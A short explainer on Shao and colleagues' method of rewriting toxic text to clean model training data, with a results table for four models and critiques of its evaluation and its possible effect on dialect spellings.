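Shao and colleagues present this method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning existing models on a rewritten hate speech dataset. The toxicity column below shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how unnatural the output is, as scored by another model, and variety is the number of different word pairs relative to length.

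| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% → 18% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% → 16% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 79% → 16% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 59% → 13% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

(The abstract gives a drop from 42% to 18% for GPT-2 XL, but the 42% is the result of the best earlier methods, not the original model.)

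Toxicity fell sharply in all four models, but their writing became less natural and much more repetitive. The small hateful model seems necessary, because GPT-2 XL's toxicity fell only from 54% to 48% when the researchers used just the instructions to rewrite politely. They didn't compare rewriting with deleting the same passages, so the experiment can't show how much a developer gains by keeping them in a new form. They also used Detoxify both to choose the rewritten versions and to score the results.

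Rewriting can change a passage's voice even when it preserves the subject. Shao and colleagues warn that sarcasm, emotional intensity and style may suffer, and they relied mostly on automatic measures instead of asking readers. The rewritten dataset had a smaller vocabulary, partly because rewriting removed "non-standard spellings". Many spellings that reflect African American pronunciation would fit that description, so rewriting could remove them from a page while keeping what its author said.
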